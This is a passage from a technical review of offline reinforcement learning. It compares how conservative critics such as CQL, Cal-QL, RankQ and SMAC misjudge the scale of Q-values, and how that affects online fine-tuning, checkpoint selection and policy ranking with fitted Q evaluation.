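As long as $Q(s,a)$ is above $V^{\mu}(s)$, the maximum equals $Q(s,a)$, and training can reduce the penalty by lowering $Q(s,a)$. Once $Q(s,a)$ falls below $V^{\mu}(s)$, the maximum is constant. Lowering $Q(s,a)$ further no longer reduces the penalty, so the penalty stops pushing it down.

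For a table, we can again solve for each entry separately. Above the floor, the solution is the same as for CQL. Below it, only the raising term and the squared error remain, and they balance at $T(s,a)+\alpha$. Together, these give

$$Q(s,a)=\min\left\{T(s,a)+\alpha,\;\max\left[V^{\mu}(s),\;T(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)}-1\right)\right]\right\}$$

In the earlier one-step example, the behaviour policy's return of 1.02 serves as the floor:

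| | Common action | Rare action | State value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.160 |
| CQL (Equation 2) | 1.078 | 0.500 | 0.616 |
| Cal-QL | 1.078 | 1.020 | 1.032 |

The underestimation gap shrinks from 0.544 to 0.128, but the two actions are still ranked in the wrong order, because the floor stops the penalty on the rare action without removing the bonus on the common one.

The formula also shows that the floor fails when the target is more than $\alpha$ below $V^{\mu}(s)$, because the raising term is then too weak to lift the Q-value that far. Nakamoto and colleagues therefore claim the property in the tabular case only for a large enough $\alpha$. For neural networks, they found that it held on average over the dataset's states, but they do not guarantee it for every state.

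The Cal-QL example code applies the floor only to actions sampled from the current policy. The penalty also lowers the Q-values of uniformly random actions, which can fall much further without the floor. A check for reference calibration should therefore average Q-values over the policy's own actions.

### A value between two returns

If the lower bound from CQL also holds, the learned value lies between two true returns:

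$$V^{\mu}(s)\le\hat V(s)\le V^{\pi}(s)$$

The two bounds limit the error but don't make the prediction accurate. If the reference policy earns 0.4 and the learned policy earns 0.8, any prediction from 0.4 to 0.8 satisfies both. The interval is exactly as wide as the learned policy's improvement over the reference policy, so the prediction is least informative when offline training has worked best. A prediction near the lower bound adds almost nothing to what the recorded returns already show.

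When the learned policy is worse than the reference in some state, a value estimate there cannot be both at least the reference's return and at most the learned policy's return. In the one-step example, a policy that always takes the common action earns 1.00, while the reference earns 1.02. CQL predicts 0.989 for this policy, which is a valid lower bound, but Cal-QL predicts 1.02, which is too high. Cal-QL's floor therefore hides a deterioration that the CQL value might have revealed, and a Cal-QL value should not be treated as a lower bound without separate evidence that the policy improves on the data.

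Nakamoto and colleagues also analysed how the floor affects regret, the total return lost during online training compared with the best policy. In round $k$, the expected loss from a starting state splits into two parts:

$$V^*(s_0)-V^{\pi_k}(s_0)=\left[V^*(s_0)-\max_a Q_k(s_0,a)\right]+\left[\max_a Q_k(s_0,a)-V^{\pi_k}(s_0)\right]$$

Values that are too low enlarge the first part, and values that are too high enlarge the second. A floor at the reference policy's value, $V^{\mu}$, keeps the first part from exceeding $V^*-V^{\mu}$. If the best policy earns 1 and the reference earns 0.4, this limit is a loose 0.6 per episode. If the reference earns 0.95, the limit is 0.05. The Cal-QL theorem, which covers an idealised version of the algorithm, gives the clearest advantage when the data come from a nearly optimal policy. With a poor reference, it reduces to an earlier guarantee for training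 without calibration.

### One recorded return as the floor

The true $V^{\mu}(s)$ is an average over many possible episodes. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026), in *Rainbow-DemoRL*, point out that in continuous control no two recorded states are identical, so only one episode contributes to the estimate for each state. In the simplest version of Cal-QL, the floor is the return from that state to the end of that episode.

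This makes no difference if the environment and the behaviour policy are deterministic, because every episode from a state would earn the same return. If either is random, the floor can be badly wrong in a single state. Suppose the behaviour policy succeeds half the time from a group of similar states, ignoring discounting. The correct floor is 0.5, but each recorded return is either 0 or 1. In a state where the recorded episode succeeded, the floor is 1, which may be more than any policy could earn on average.

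The errors also don't cancel out. Suppose the critic outputs 0.3 for the policy's actions throughout this group. With a floor of 0.5, the downward push would be off everywhere. With single returns, it is off in the half of the states that led to success and fully on in the other half, so on average it has half its usual strength. This holds for any output between 0 and 1, so the floor weakens the penalty but doesn't stop it at the reference policy's value.

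A network that predicts the average recorded return would give a smoother floor for the Q-values. Nakamoto and colleagues tried this on a simulated kitchen robot, and the policies' scores barely changed. We can't tell from those scores whether the Q-values were equally close to the true returns.

### Results on eleven tasks

The 2023 experiments covered 11 tasks. Four were Antmaze tasks, and in three others a robot arm had to complete up to four jobs in a kitchen. Another three used a five-fingered hand to turn a pen, open a door or move a ball, and the last was the pick-and-place task. In the table below, scores run from 0 to 100, and regret is the average shortfall during online training, where 1 is the worst possible.

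| Tasks | CQL score, before and after | Cal-QL score, before and after | CQL regret | Cal-QL regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes (average of 4) | 47 → 90 | 47 → 95 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Kitchen (average of 3) | 47 → 53 | 42 → 76 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Pen | 55 → 13 | 79 → 99 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Door | 22 → 88 | 35 → 92 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Ball | 6 → 69 | 3 → 98 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Pick and place | 50 → 97 | 49 → 99 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
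| Average of all 11 | 42 → 71 | 44 → 90 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Before online training, the two methods had almost the same average score, so offline performance did little to predict how differently they would develop. Cal-QL had the lower regret on every task. Much of the difference in the averages comes from the pen task, where CQL's score collapsed and did not recover. Without that task, the final average scores would be 77 for CQL and 90 for Cal-QL, and the average regrets would be 0.36 and 0.24.

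The collapse may not be typical. In *RankQ*, Choi and Xu (2026) ran the code Nakamoto and colleagues released and could not reproduce the published scores for CQL and Cal-QL. Results varied widely between random seeds. In their runs on the pen task, CQL improved from 53 to 82 and Cal-QL from 75 to 99. On the seven tasks both groups tested, Cal-QL's average lead in the final score was 20 points in 2023 and 12 in the rerun, although Choi and Xu changed some training settings for the door and ball tasks. Cal-QL still came out ahead, but low values do not reliably ruin a policy.

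A floor does not help everywhere. Nakamoto and colleagues also tested 15 datasets for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, which give rewards at every step. CQL's average regret there was 0.12 and Cal-QL's was 0.17, with Cal-QL worse on 13 of the 15. The 2020 Hopper comparison is consistent with this, since CQL's predictions there differed from the measured returns by an estimated eighth or less, which left a floor little to correct.

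### When to expect a bad scale

Nakamoto and colleagues tested the effect of the dataset in a medium-sized maze. They made a narrow dataset with a scripted controller that always walked from the same start to the same goal, and compared it with a standard dataset of varied routes. On the varied data, CQL and Cal-QL had similar Q-values and similar scores. On the narrow data, CQL's Q-values were much lower. When online training began, these values rose while CQL's success rate fell and never recovered. Cal-QL's success rate did not drop.

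When Q-values are stored in a table, they should not fall far below the recorded returns. The behaviour policy incurs no penalty, so its predicted value equals its return in the recorded data. The policy with the highest predicted value must have a value at least that high, so CQL already satisfies reference calibration on average over the starting states. Values far below the recorded returns must therefore come from something the tabular analysis leaves out. Nakamoto and colleagues attribute these low values to approximation errors in the network, which they expect to be worse with narrow data.

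The Cal-QL paper also reports the bounding rate, the share of recorded steps on which the floor is active because the critic's output is below it. The rate stayed close to zero on the varied data but was much higher on the narrow data. An engineer can calculate the same rate for an ordinary CQL critic using only the dataset, and a high rate is a warning that the scale may be too low for online training.

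Single returns also make the bounding rate noisy. If half of the episodes from a group of states succeed, a critic that correctly outputs 0.5 for the behaviour policy has a bounding rate of 50 per cent, because its value is below the recorded return whenever an episode succeeds. If 95 per cent of the recorded episodes fail, the rate cannot exceed 5 per cent for any critic with positive outputs, even one that outputs 0.05 for a policy worth 0.8. A low rate therefore shows at most that the values are not below the behaviour policy's returns, and they can still be far below the learned policy's.

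Comparing averages over the same states avoids some of this noise. If the critic's average state value is clearly below the average recorded return, either the learned policy is worse than the behaviour policy or the values are too low. Some rollouts would show which explanation is right, but either way it would be unwise to start online training without investigating further.

Kim and Oh provide an extreme case. They recorded 200,000 steps of Walker2d with a policy of known quality and trained several critics on them:

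| | Score | Average Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 20 | about 193 |
| CQL | 45.9 | 75.9 |
| Conservative Peng's Q(λ), λ = 0.3 | 63.5 | 129.6 |
| Conservative Peng's Q(λ), λ = 0.7 | 81.3 | 174.3 |
| Near-optimal policy | 100 | about 268 |

CQL's policy scored more than twice as high as the behaviour policy, but its average Q-value was less than half the behaviour policy's value. If the true value of CQL's policy lies between those of the behaviour policy and the near-optimal policy, CQL underestimated it by between 117 and 192. Among the three conservative critics, a higher value went with a higher score. But choosing between CQL's policy and the behaviour policy by comparing the CQL critic's output with the behaviour policy's value would have meant keeping the worse policy.

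### A bound on a mixture of policies

Conservative Peng's Q(λ), which Kim and Oh propose, raises the values without a floor. It uses an average of targets that follow the recording for one, two or more steps before using the critic's estimate, rather than a single one-step target. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much weight the longer stretches receive. With λ = 0, the method is the same as CQL.

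The behaviour policy chose the actions along those stretches, and the method does not correct for this. Its critic therefore evaluates a mixture that follows the behaviour policy with probability λ at each step and the learned policy otherwise. Kim and Oh's lower bound applies to the value of this mixture and, like CQL's, requires a large enough $\alpha$.

In the repeating example, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the behaviour policy earns 10.2, the evaluated policy earns 11.6, and their mixture with λ = 0.5 earns 10.9. The penalty averages to zero over the behaviour policy's actions, so mixing halves the amount subtracted, from 5.44 to 2.72. The mixture's predicted value is therefore 8.18, compared with CQL's 6.16 for the evaluated policy.

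But people usually run the learned policy alone, and a lower bound for the mixture may not hold for that policy. In this example, a policy that always takes the common action earns 10.0, and its equal mixture with the behaviour policy earns 10.1. A prediction of 10.05 would be a valid lower bound for the mixture but too high for the learned policy alone. The method's higher values may be closer to the truth, as they probably were on Walker2d, but part of the increase comes from evaluating a different policy.

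When Kim and Oh continued training from this critic online on simulated robots, the average Q-value did not fall. When they started from CQL and switched to soft actor-critic without a penalty, performance dropped more with a larger $\alpha$. Cal-QL avoided the drop but improved much more slowly.

### Training the order of actions

The policy update depends on how the critic ranks actions, and it can work without an accurate scale. RankQ, Choi and Xu's method, trains this ranking directly. For each recorded action from a successful episode, it makes a slightly altered copy and a strongly altered copy, and draws a random action and an action recorded in another state. The critic should rank the original above all four, the slightly altered copy above the strongly altered copy, and the strongly altered copy above the random action. Actions from failed episodes need only rank above random ones.

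Each comparison between a preferred action $a^+$ and another action $a^-$ adds

$$\log\left(1+e^{\,Q(s,a^-)-Q(s,a^+)}\right)$$

to the usual squared error. This term is 0.69 when the two Q-values are equal, 0.05 when the preferred action leads by 3, and 3.05 when it trails by 3. Adding 100 to both Q-values changes nothing. The ranking terms therefore contain no information about the scale, which depends entirely on the ordinary error term. Ranking may still distort the values, since it keeps pushing the preferred actions up and the others down. A RankQ value comes with no claim to be a lower bound, and its order within a state partly reflects the assumption that actions close to a successful one are good.

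Choi and Xu object to Cal-QL mainly because it still favours every recorded action over the alternatives, including actions from failed episodes. They tested this by fine-tuning a large pretrained model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. Its initial success rate at stacking cubes in simulation was 24 per cent, so most of the 200 recorded episodes were failures. After online training, RankQ reached 94 per cent, Cal-QL 30 per cent and CQL 26 per cent. Cal-QL's floor on the values can have little effect with such data, because the floor from a failed episode is zero.

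RankQ's advantage over Cal-QL was smaller with more data. After training on 800 recorded episodes and far more online experience, RankQ stacked the cubes in 88 per cent of simulated attempts and Cal-QL in 74 per cent. The researchers then ran each policy 72 times on a real robot. An intermediate version of the RankQ policy succeeded 64 times, and the final version and the Cal-QL policy each succeeded 61 times. These differences are too small to show which policy is better.

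On the pen task, RankQ's policy succeeded only 5 per cent of the time after offline training, compared with 75 per cent for Cal-QL. After online training, RankQ reached 97 per cent and Cal-QL 99 per cent. A critic can be a good starting point for further training even if its first policy is poor, and neither the offline score nor the level of the Q-values would have shown this.

### Drops that a better scale does not prevent

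In *SMAC*, de Lara and Shkurti offer a different explanation for the early drop. They propose that offline training often ends at network parameters that give a good return, but that a region of parameters with poor returns separates these from the better ones found online. To test this, they took policies from before and after online training and ran others with parameters on the straight line between them. In the kitchen and door tasks, policies along the line did worse than the offline policy for every existing method they tested, and the return from these methods also dropped at the start of online training. The evidence is suggestive, but they acknowledge that real training does not follow a straight line.

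Their method, also called SMAC, trains the slope of the critic's output with respect to the action. The slope should point towards actions common in successful recordings. If those actions follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, the slope of its log-density at 0.9 is $-0.4/0.04=-10$. The method multiplies this slope by a factor that it learns for each state. With a factor of 0.1, the Q-value at 0.9 should fall at a rate of 1 per unit of action. As in RankQ, adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state would not change this part of the objective.

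When de Lara and Shkurti continued training with soft actor-critic and no penalty, Cal-QL's performance dropped in three of the four environments where they used it. SMAC's performance did not drop in any of the six environments where it was tested, and in four of them its regret was 34 to 58 per cent lower than the best alternative's. Choi and Xu saw a similar failure in the two large mazes, where the success rates of Cal-QL policies fell from 25 to 30 per cent to zero after the same switch. RankQ policies also failed there. Q-values on a reasonable scale are therefore not enough to make online training safe, at least when the training objective changes at the same time.

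These results do not rule out the explanation based on low values, because SMAC and Cal-QL differ in much more than scale. A more direct test would add a constant to all the outputs of a CQL critic just before online training. This would correct the average without changing the critic's slopes or how it ranks actions. Scale would be the likely cause if the drop disappeared, and the shape of the critic would be the more likely cause if the drop remained.

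More data did not remove the drop in *SMAC* either, even when the dataset was large enough for offline training to find an optimal policy. Varied data did prevent the drop in the maze experiment, but that data covered many routes, while de Lara and Shkurti enlarged their datasets with more episodes from a single policy that succeeded 70 per cent of the time.

It may sometimes be better to discard the values. Bhatt and colleagues compared many ways of using recorded demonstrations to speed up online training on simulated tasks such as picking up and pushing cubes. Training a policy to imitate the demonstrations and pairing it with an untrained critic consistently helped, whatever they combined it with. Starting from a conservative critic often did not help, which they attribute to the experience needed to correct the scale of its values. The demonstrations were all close to the best available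 performance, and CQL's values in the maze had been lowest on this kind of narrow data. On harder tasks, however, starting from Cal-QL became more useful.

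## Reading the course of Q-values during robot training

An engineer who can't run rollouts has to decide how long to train without testing the policy. Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained CQL for a million steps on every D4RL task, although too much training can make a policy worse. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed watching how the Q-values change during training. Its main rule compares values only within one training run, so the values do not have to be on the right scale.

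### A peak in the average Q-value

In the workflow, a CQL run overfits if its training objective becomes very low but its policy earns a poor return. The return can't be measured offline, so the researchers track the average Q-value of the recorded actions. If this average rises and then falls with further training, they conclude that the run is overfitting and choose the checkpoint (a saved copy of the networks) at the peak. When the policy learns more slowly than the critic, the next checkpoint may be better.

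Their explanation is that the Q-values lowered by CQL's penalty enter the training targets for earlier steps and eventually lower the average Q-value of recorded actions too. By then, the recorded actions usually have the highest Q-values in their states, so further training moves the policy back towards the behaviour policy and undoes any earlier improvement.

A table shows when such a fall is possible. The penalty averages to zero over the recorded actions, so it can affect their average Q-value only through the values of the next states. Let $f_k$ be that average after round $k$ and $\bar r$ the average recorded reward. If the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and the next states in the data are distributed like the recorded states, then

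$$f_{k+1}-f_k=\left[\bar r-(1-\gamma)f_k\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_a Q_k(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q_k(s,a)]\right]$$

The second term cannot be negative. The first is negative only if the average Q-value, $f_k$, exceeds $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$, the average return in the data. In the earlier example with a repeating state, $\bar r=1.02$ and $\gamma=0.9$, so this return is 10.2. If $f_k$ is 9, the first term is 0.12 and the average Q-value must rise. If $f_k$ is 12, the first term is −0.18, and the average Q-value falls unless the highest Q-value exceeds the recorded actions' average by more than 0.2.

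The researchers infer that predicted Q-values can begin to fall only after training has found a policy better than the behaviour policy, so they expect a good policy near the peak. Their theorem gives conditions under which the predicted values can fall, but it does not prove that the real return falls with them. The rule of looking for a good policy near the peak therefore depends on experiments.

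### Underfitting and the corrections

A run underfits if training cannot make its objective small. The average Q-value then usually rises or levels off, while the one-step error, the CQL penalty or both remain large. The researchers decide what counts as large by training again with a more capable network. If the training errors shrink, the original run was underfitting.

Multiplying the one-step error by the length of the task gives an estimate of the error in the Q-values. In one simulated task with 30 steps and rewards of 0 or 1, the one-step error was between 1 and 2, which suggested an error of 30 to 60 in the Q-values. The true values of any two policies could differ by at most 30, so the critic was of little use for choosing between them. This estimate assumes that errors add up along the episode, so it is closer to a worst case than to a measurement.

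The workflow's recommended remedy for overfitting is to limit what the critic can learn. One way is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Another is an information bottleneck, which adds noise to the network's internal representations of states and penalises those that carry too much detail.

For underfitting, it recommends a larger policy network, such as a ResNet, or an additional penalty on the critic. This penalty, introduced in *DR3* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021), pushes apart the critic's representations of consecutive steps, which bootstrapping tends to make too similar.

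The penalty weight $\alpha$ is the last thing to adjust. If the Q-values still fall after a correction for overfitting, the engineer should try a smaller $\alpha$. If a more capable network cannot reduce the CQL penalty, $\alpha$ should be larger.

### Results in simulation and on two robots

In two simulated tasks, a WidowX robot arm used camera images to place an object in a tray or take one out of a drawer, with a reward of 1 for success. The researchers trained CQL on datasets of 50, 100, 500 and 10,000 recorded episodes. With the smaller datasets, the average Q-value rose and then fell, and the policy at the peak performed almost as well as the best one in the run. With 100 episodes, the information bottleneck prevented this fall and improved the policies, roughly doubling performance in the drawer task.

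Another test kept the dataset at 5,000 episodes but varied the number of object types from 1 to 35. The average Q-value did not generally fall, but the one-step error was large with ten or more types, and the policies performed worse as the number of types grew. Combining a ResNet policy with the DR3 penalty improved performance for 10, 20 and 35 types.

The researchers then trained a real Sawyer arm to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer, with 100 recorded episodes for each task. The average Q-value did not fall and the training errors were large, so they diagnosed underfitting. Replacing the policy's three convolutional layers with a nine-layer ResNet raised the success rate from 0 to 9 out of 12 for the lid and from 0 to 8 out of 12 for the drawer.

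On a real WidowX arm, they used 200 episodes from a scripted policy that succeeded 35 per cent of the time. The Q-values rose and fell, and the rule selected the checkpoint at epoch 50 (an epoch is a fixed amount of training). The table gives the number of successes in nine trials:

| | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL with bottleneck | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

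The bottleneck hardly raised the best success rate, but it made the choice of checkpoint much less critical after epoch 50.

The Sawyer improvements are unlikely to be due to chance. If the old and new drawer policies were equally good, a split as extreme as 0 and 8 successes would occur less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The WidowX evidence is weaker. If two equally good policies had 11 successes between them, the selected one would lead by 7 to 4 or more about 17 per cent of the time. The decline to two successes at epoch 200 is more convincing, because a drop at least that large would occur only about 3 per cent of the time if the policies were equally good. None of these trials measures how reliably the rule would work in new training runs.

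The improvements also do not fully confirm the diagnoses, because a larger network might have helped the Sawyer robot regardless of how its Q-values changed. A stronger test would apply both kinds of correction to every run and check whether the recommended one works better.

### Other reasons for a falling curve

A fall in the average Q-value can be harmless or even welcome. If the critic overestimates early in training and the penalty later corrects it, the average falls as the predictions improve. In the version of CQL that adjusts $\alpha$ automatically, a fall may also follow an increase in $\alpha$, so it helps to plot $\alpha$ beside the Q-values.

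The curve can fall while the policy improves. Suppose a strong entropy bonus in the repeating example raises the policy's probability of taking the rare action from 0.19 to 0.5. With $\alpha=0.1$, the recorded actions' average Q-value settles at 9.32 instead of 10.28 because the policy is further from the data, but the policy's real return rises from 10.38 to 11.0. The workflow's theorem excludes this case because it assumes that the policy always takes the action with the highest Q-value, whereas CQL policies usually have some randomness.

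The penalty weight $\alpha$ also matters. The researchers used $\alpha=1$ in their main experiments and tried values from 0 to 50 in simulation. The rule found relatively good checkpoints for weights from 0.1 to 10, although the policies were often poor at 10. At 50, the curve still had a peak, but every checkpoint performed badly because training had mostly imitated the data. At 0.01, the curve levelled off and the policy was poor. An engineer who kept lowering $\alpha$ until the curve stopped falling could therefore end up below the useful range.

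The rule needs a different quantity for BRAC, a method that subtracts a penalty for distance from the behaviour policy when it computes targets. BRAC's critic does not include the penalty for the current action, so the researchers added it:

$$Q_c(s,a)=Q(s,a)+w\log\hat\beta(a|s)$$

Here $\hat\beta$ is a learned model of the behaviour policy and $w$ is the penalty's weight. In the simulated drawer task with 100 episodes, the average of $Q_c$ rose and then fell, and the checkpoint near its peak was close to the best. Dropout prevented the fall and the accompanying collapse in performance. The researchers do not recommend the rule for methods such as BEAR, which constrain the policy in each state but do not carry a penalty back through the Q-values.

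### Flat curves and the size of the return

A policy can be useless even if its Q-value curve never falls. The Sawyer policies that failed all their trials had such curves, and only the large training errors revealed the problem. The *DR3* experiments suggest that a policy can also deteriorate while passing both of the workflow's tests, with a flat curve and a small training loss. On Atari games, CQL's average Q-value often levelled off while its representations of consecutive steps kept becoming more similar by the paper's measure. When CQL continued training from a good checkpoint, the policy got worse immediately even though the training loss stayed small.

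Kumar and colleagues attribute at least part of this deterioration to the growing similarity, which is a different explanation from a drift back to the behaviour policy. On the simulated Walker2d and Ant robots, CQL's performance collapsed within about 1 to 1.5 million steps. None of the CQL penalty weights they tried, from 1 to 20, prevented the collapse, but adding the DR3 penalty did.

The curve doesn't show how large the return is either, since adding a constant to every Q-value would leave the peak where it was. The workflow's researchers also plotted the policy's predicted value at the start of an episode, which is closer to what an engineer wants to know. In two simulated tasks with 50 episodes each, this curve led to the same checkpoint as the average over recorded actions. But each prediction still underestimates the return by an unknown amount, so the agreement supports the choice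 of checkpoint and not the predicted return.

### Later tests and other stopping rules

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (2022), by some of the same researchers, applied the workflow to more tasks. The average success rate rose from 18 to 42 per cent across three simulated arm tasks and from 49 to 58 per cent across four robot-hand tasks. Scores rose on five Atari games and fell on two. According to the paper, the workflow does not settle every tuning decision.

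In the robot-hand tasks, the Q-values fell throughout training and often became extremely negative, although the rewards were only 0 or 1. This is inconsistent with the theorem, because the equation above implies that, for a policy that always takes the highest-valued action, the average Q-value can fall back towards the recorded return but not below it. Network errors or a policy far from the narrow data could produce negative values. Dropout still helped, so the rule may work for reasons other than the one its theorem describes.

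The same study treated stable curves in the mazes and Atari games as a sign of underfitting. In the 2021 WidowX experiment, however, a stable curve showed that the bottleneck had corrected overfitting. An engineer therefore cannot choose a fix from the curve's shape alone and has to base the choice on the training errors.

*Pre-Training for Robots* (2022) followed the Q-values along an episode instead. In a successful demonstration with a reward only at the end, the correct value rises as the robot approaches success. With $\gamma=0.99$, for example, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.61 from 50 steps away and 0.90 from 10 steps away. The researchers plotted Q-values on held-out demonstrations and chose the checkpoint with the steadiest rise. On a door-opening task, the selected checkpoint succeeded and an over-trained one with nearly flat values failed. This comparison was illustrative, and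 the method needs successful demonstrations, but it checks whether Q-values rise toward success, which an average over the whole dataset cannot show.

Another check is the critic's error on held-out steps. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, found that high one-step error on these steps was the main obstacle to efficient online training, and used this error to select models. Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, found that larger training batches could increase the error in small networks, while larger networks tolerated these batches better. A second critic trained on a small network's targets still had high held-out error even when it was large, so the main problem was the targets.

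Fu and colleagues thus addressed overfitting by increasing capacity, whereas the workflow recommends reducing it. The two results do not directly conflict, because Fu and colleagues studied online training without a conservative penalty and defined overfitting by held-out error. But the results suggest measuring that error before limiting a critic's capacity just because its Q-values have fallen.

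Other recent work is only indirectly relevant to the rule. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) took each run's result from the training step whose predicted starting value was closest to the recorded return. This method uses the level of the values, so it can reject an accurate critic because the policy has improved on the data. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) studied checkpoints of robot policies trained by imitation. Judging each checkpoint by the best of several sampled actions favoured early checkpoints, which occasionally produced an action close to the expert's but also produced many poor ones.

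*NFQ2.0* (2025) tested offline training without CQL's penalty on CartPole, where a moving cart balances a pole. Even with a learning rate ten times smaller than in the earlier online runs, performance clearly deteriorated within 400 updates in two of three runs. The paper concludes that such training still needs evaluation runs, especially on a new system whose typical learning curves are still unknown.

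## Ranking policies by their own values or by a second evaluation

Tracking the Q-values during training can identify a good checkpoint within one run. But an engineer usually has several runs, with different penalty weights, networks and random seeds, and can deploy only one policy. The simplest rule is to choose the policy whose critic predicts the highest value at the start of an episode. The alternative is to ignore those critics and re-evaluate every finished policy with the same procedure. Either method only needs to give the better policy a higher value, even if the values themselves are inaccurate.

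### What valid lower bounds guarantee

Let $J_i$ be the true expected return of policy $i$, $\hat J_i$ its predicted value averaged over the starting states, and $g_i=J_i-\hat J_i$ its underestimation gap. Suppose that every prediction is a valid lower bound, so that no gap is negative. If $c$ is the policy with the highest predicted value and $b$ is the truly best policy, then

$$J_c\ge\hat J_c\ge\hat J_b$$

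$$J_b-J_c\le J_b-\hat J_b=g_b$$

The strongest argument for choosing by conservative values is that the chosen policy earns at least its predicted value and falls short of the best policy by at most the best policy's gap. This holds however large the other candidates' gaps are.

Another advantage of lower bounds is that the highest of several valid ones is still a valid lower bound, whereas the highest of several ordinary estimates tends to be too high because of the optimizer's curse. This guarantee requires all the bounds to hold at once. If each of 20 bounds independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one fails. A bound that fails is too high, so the rule is more likely to select it.

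Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept that the argument holds when the critic always underestimates. They add that pessimistic training does not guarantee underestimation, especially when the network cannot represent the true values.

### Why the order can still be wrong

The guarantee limits the loss from the top choice, but it does not put the candidates in order. Here is an invented example with three policies:

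| Policy | True return | Predicted value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| C | 65 | 62 | 3 |

The rule selects B, which earns more than the guaranteed 70 and only 20 less than A, within the limit of 40. But A, the best policy, has the lowest predicted value, a reversal like the one in the two-action example.

Subtracting the predictions from both returns gives a sharper limit, which holds even if some of the predictions are too high:

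$$J_b-J_c\le g_b-g_c$$

If all the gaps were equal, the rule would pick the best policy however large they were. It therefore matters more that the gaps are similar than that they are small. In the 2020 Hopper comparison, they varied almost sixfold between datasets.

Conservative values are an even worse way to compare runs with different penalty weights $\alpha$. In the tabular case, a larger $\alpha$ subtracts at least as much from every policy's value as a smaller one, so the highest conservative value any policy can reach never rises with $\alpha$. Choosing the run with the highest value will therefore favour the smallest $\alpha$ the engineer tried, regardless of the data.

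To see the consequence, take the one-step problem again, with the best policy for each $\alpha$. Suppose the rare action, whose recorded trials average 1.2, is really worth either that or, because the trials were lucky, only 0.8:

| $\alpha$ | Probability of the rare action | Predicted value | True value if the rare action is worth 1.2 | True value if it is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.110 | 1.200 | 0.800 |
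| 0.1 | 0.190 | 1.029 | 1.038 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.109 | 1.021 | 1.022 | 0.978 |

The engineer sees the same predictions in both cases, but they rank the three policies correctly in the first case and in reverse order in the second. The engineer is trying several penalty weights to find out how much caution is needed with this data, and can't learn that from the predicted values.

Zhang and Jiang tested the rule on five Atari games, ranking candidates by their average Q-value on the recorded data. With policies trained by BCQ, a method that restricts the policy to actions similar to the recorded ones, the rule worked well on Pong but failed badly on Seaquest. They report qualitatively similar results with CQL policies, so conservative training did not make the rule dependable. The CQL candidates differed in network size, learning rate and training length but not in penalty weight, so the test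 did not include the distortion from comparing different weights. It also isn't a clean test of the lower-bound argument, because that argument concerns the policy's own actions at starting states, not the average over recorded data.

### Fitted Q evaluation step by step

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) is the usual way to evaluate a finished policy a second time from recorded data. It is a form of off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's return from data that another policy collected. The procedure is simple:

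1. Freeze the policy $\pi$ and discard the critic it was trained with.
2. Start a fresh critic $Q_0$, for example one that outputs zero everywhere.
3. For every recorded step, add the reward to the discounted value that the current critic gives to the policy's own action in the next state.
4. Fit a new critic to these targets by ordinary regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, then average them over the policy's actions in the recorded starting states.

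Miyaguchi (2022), in *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee*, writes each round as a least-squares problem over a set of functions $\mathcal{F}$, such as all the functions that a given network can represent:

$$Q_{k+1}=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\sum_{(s,a,r,s')\in\mathcal{D}}\Big(r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[Q_k(s',a')\right]-f(s,a)\Big)^2$$

In the example with a repeating state and $\gamma=0.9$, the policy that takes the rare action with probability 0.8 has a true value of 11.6. With exact data and a table, FQE estimates this value as 1.16 after one round, 2.20 after two, 7.56 after ten and 11.54 after fifty. Its estimate for the policy that takes the rare action with probability 0.19 settles at 10.38, so FQE ranks the two policies correctly. CQL with $\alpha=0.1$ reverses the order, valuing them at 6.16 and 10.29 respectively.

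FQE removes the conservative penalty, so $\alpha$ affects the value only through the policy. Training moved the policy towards actions that its own critic overestimated, and a new critic with different random weights will not repeat all of those errors. FQE also keeps the policy fixed, which gives the critic time to learn that policy's value. Zhang and Jiang often saw the policy settle long before its critic did, which left a poor estimate of the final policy.

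FQE still relies on the network's extrapolated values for untried actions and has no penalty to push them down. An FQE value may therefore be too high or too low, and is not a lower bound. FQE also has its own settings, including the network, the learning rate and the number of rounds. In the example, stopping after ten rounds would give a value about a third too low.

Miyaguchi's analysis shows how the distance from the data limits FQE's accuracy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest root-mean-square error of any regression round over the recorded data. Let $\lVert w\rVert$ be the root mean square, over the same data, of the ratio between how often the policy takes a recorded action and how often the data contain it, at whichever step of the episode this is largest. Then

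$$\left|\hat J-J\right|\le\lVert w\rVert\;\varepsilon\;(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$$

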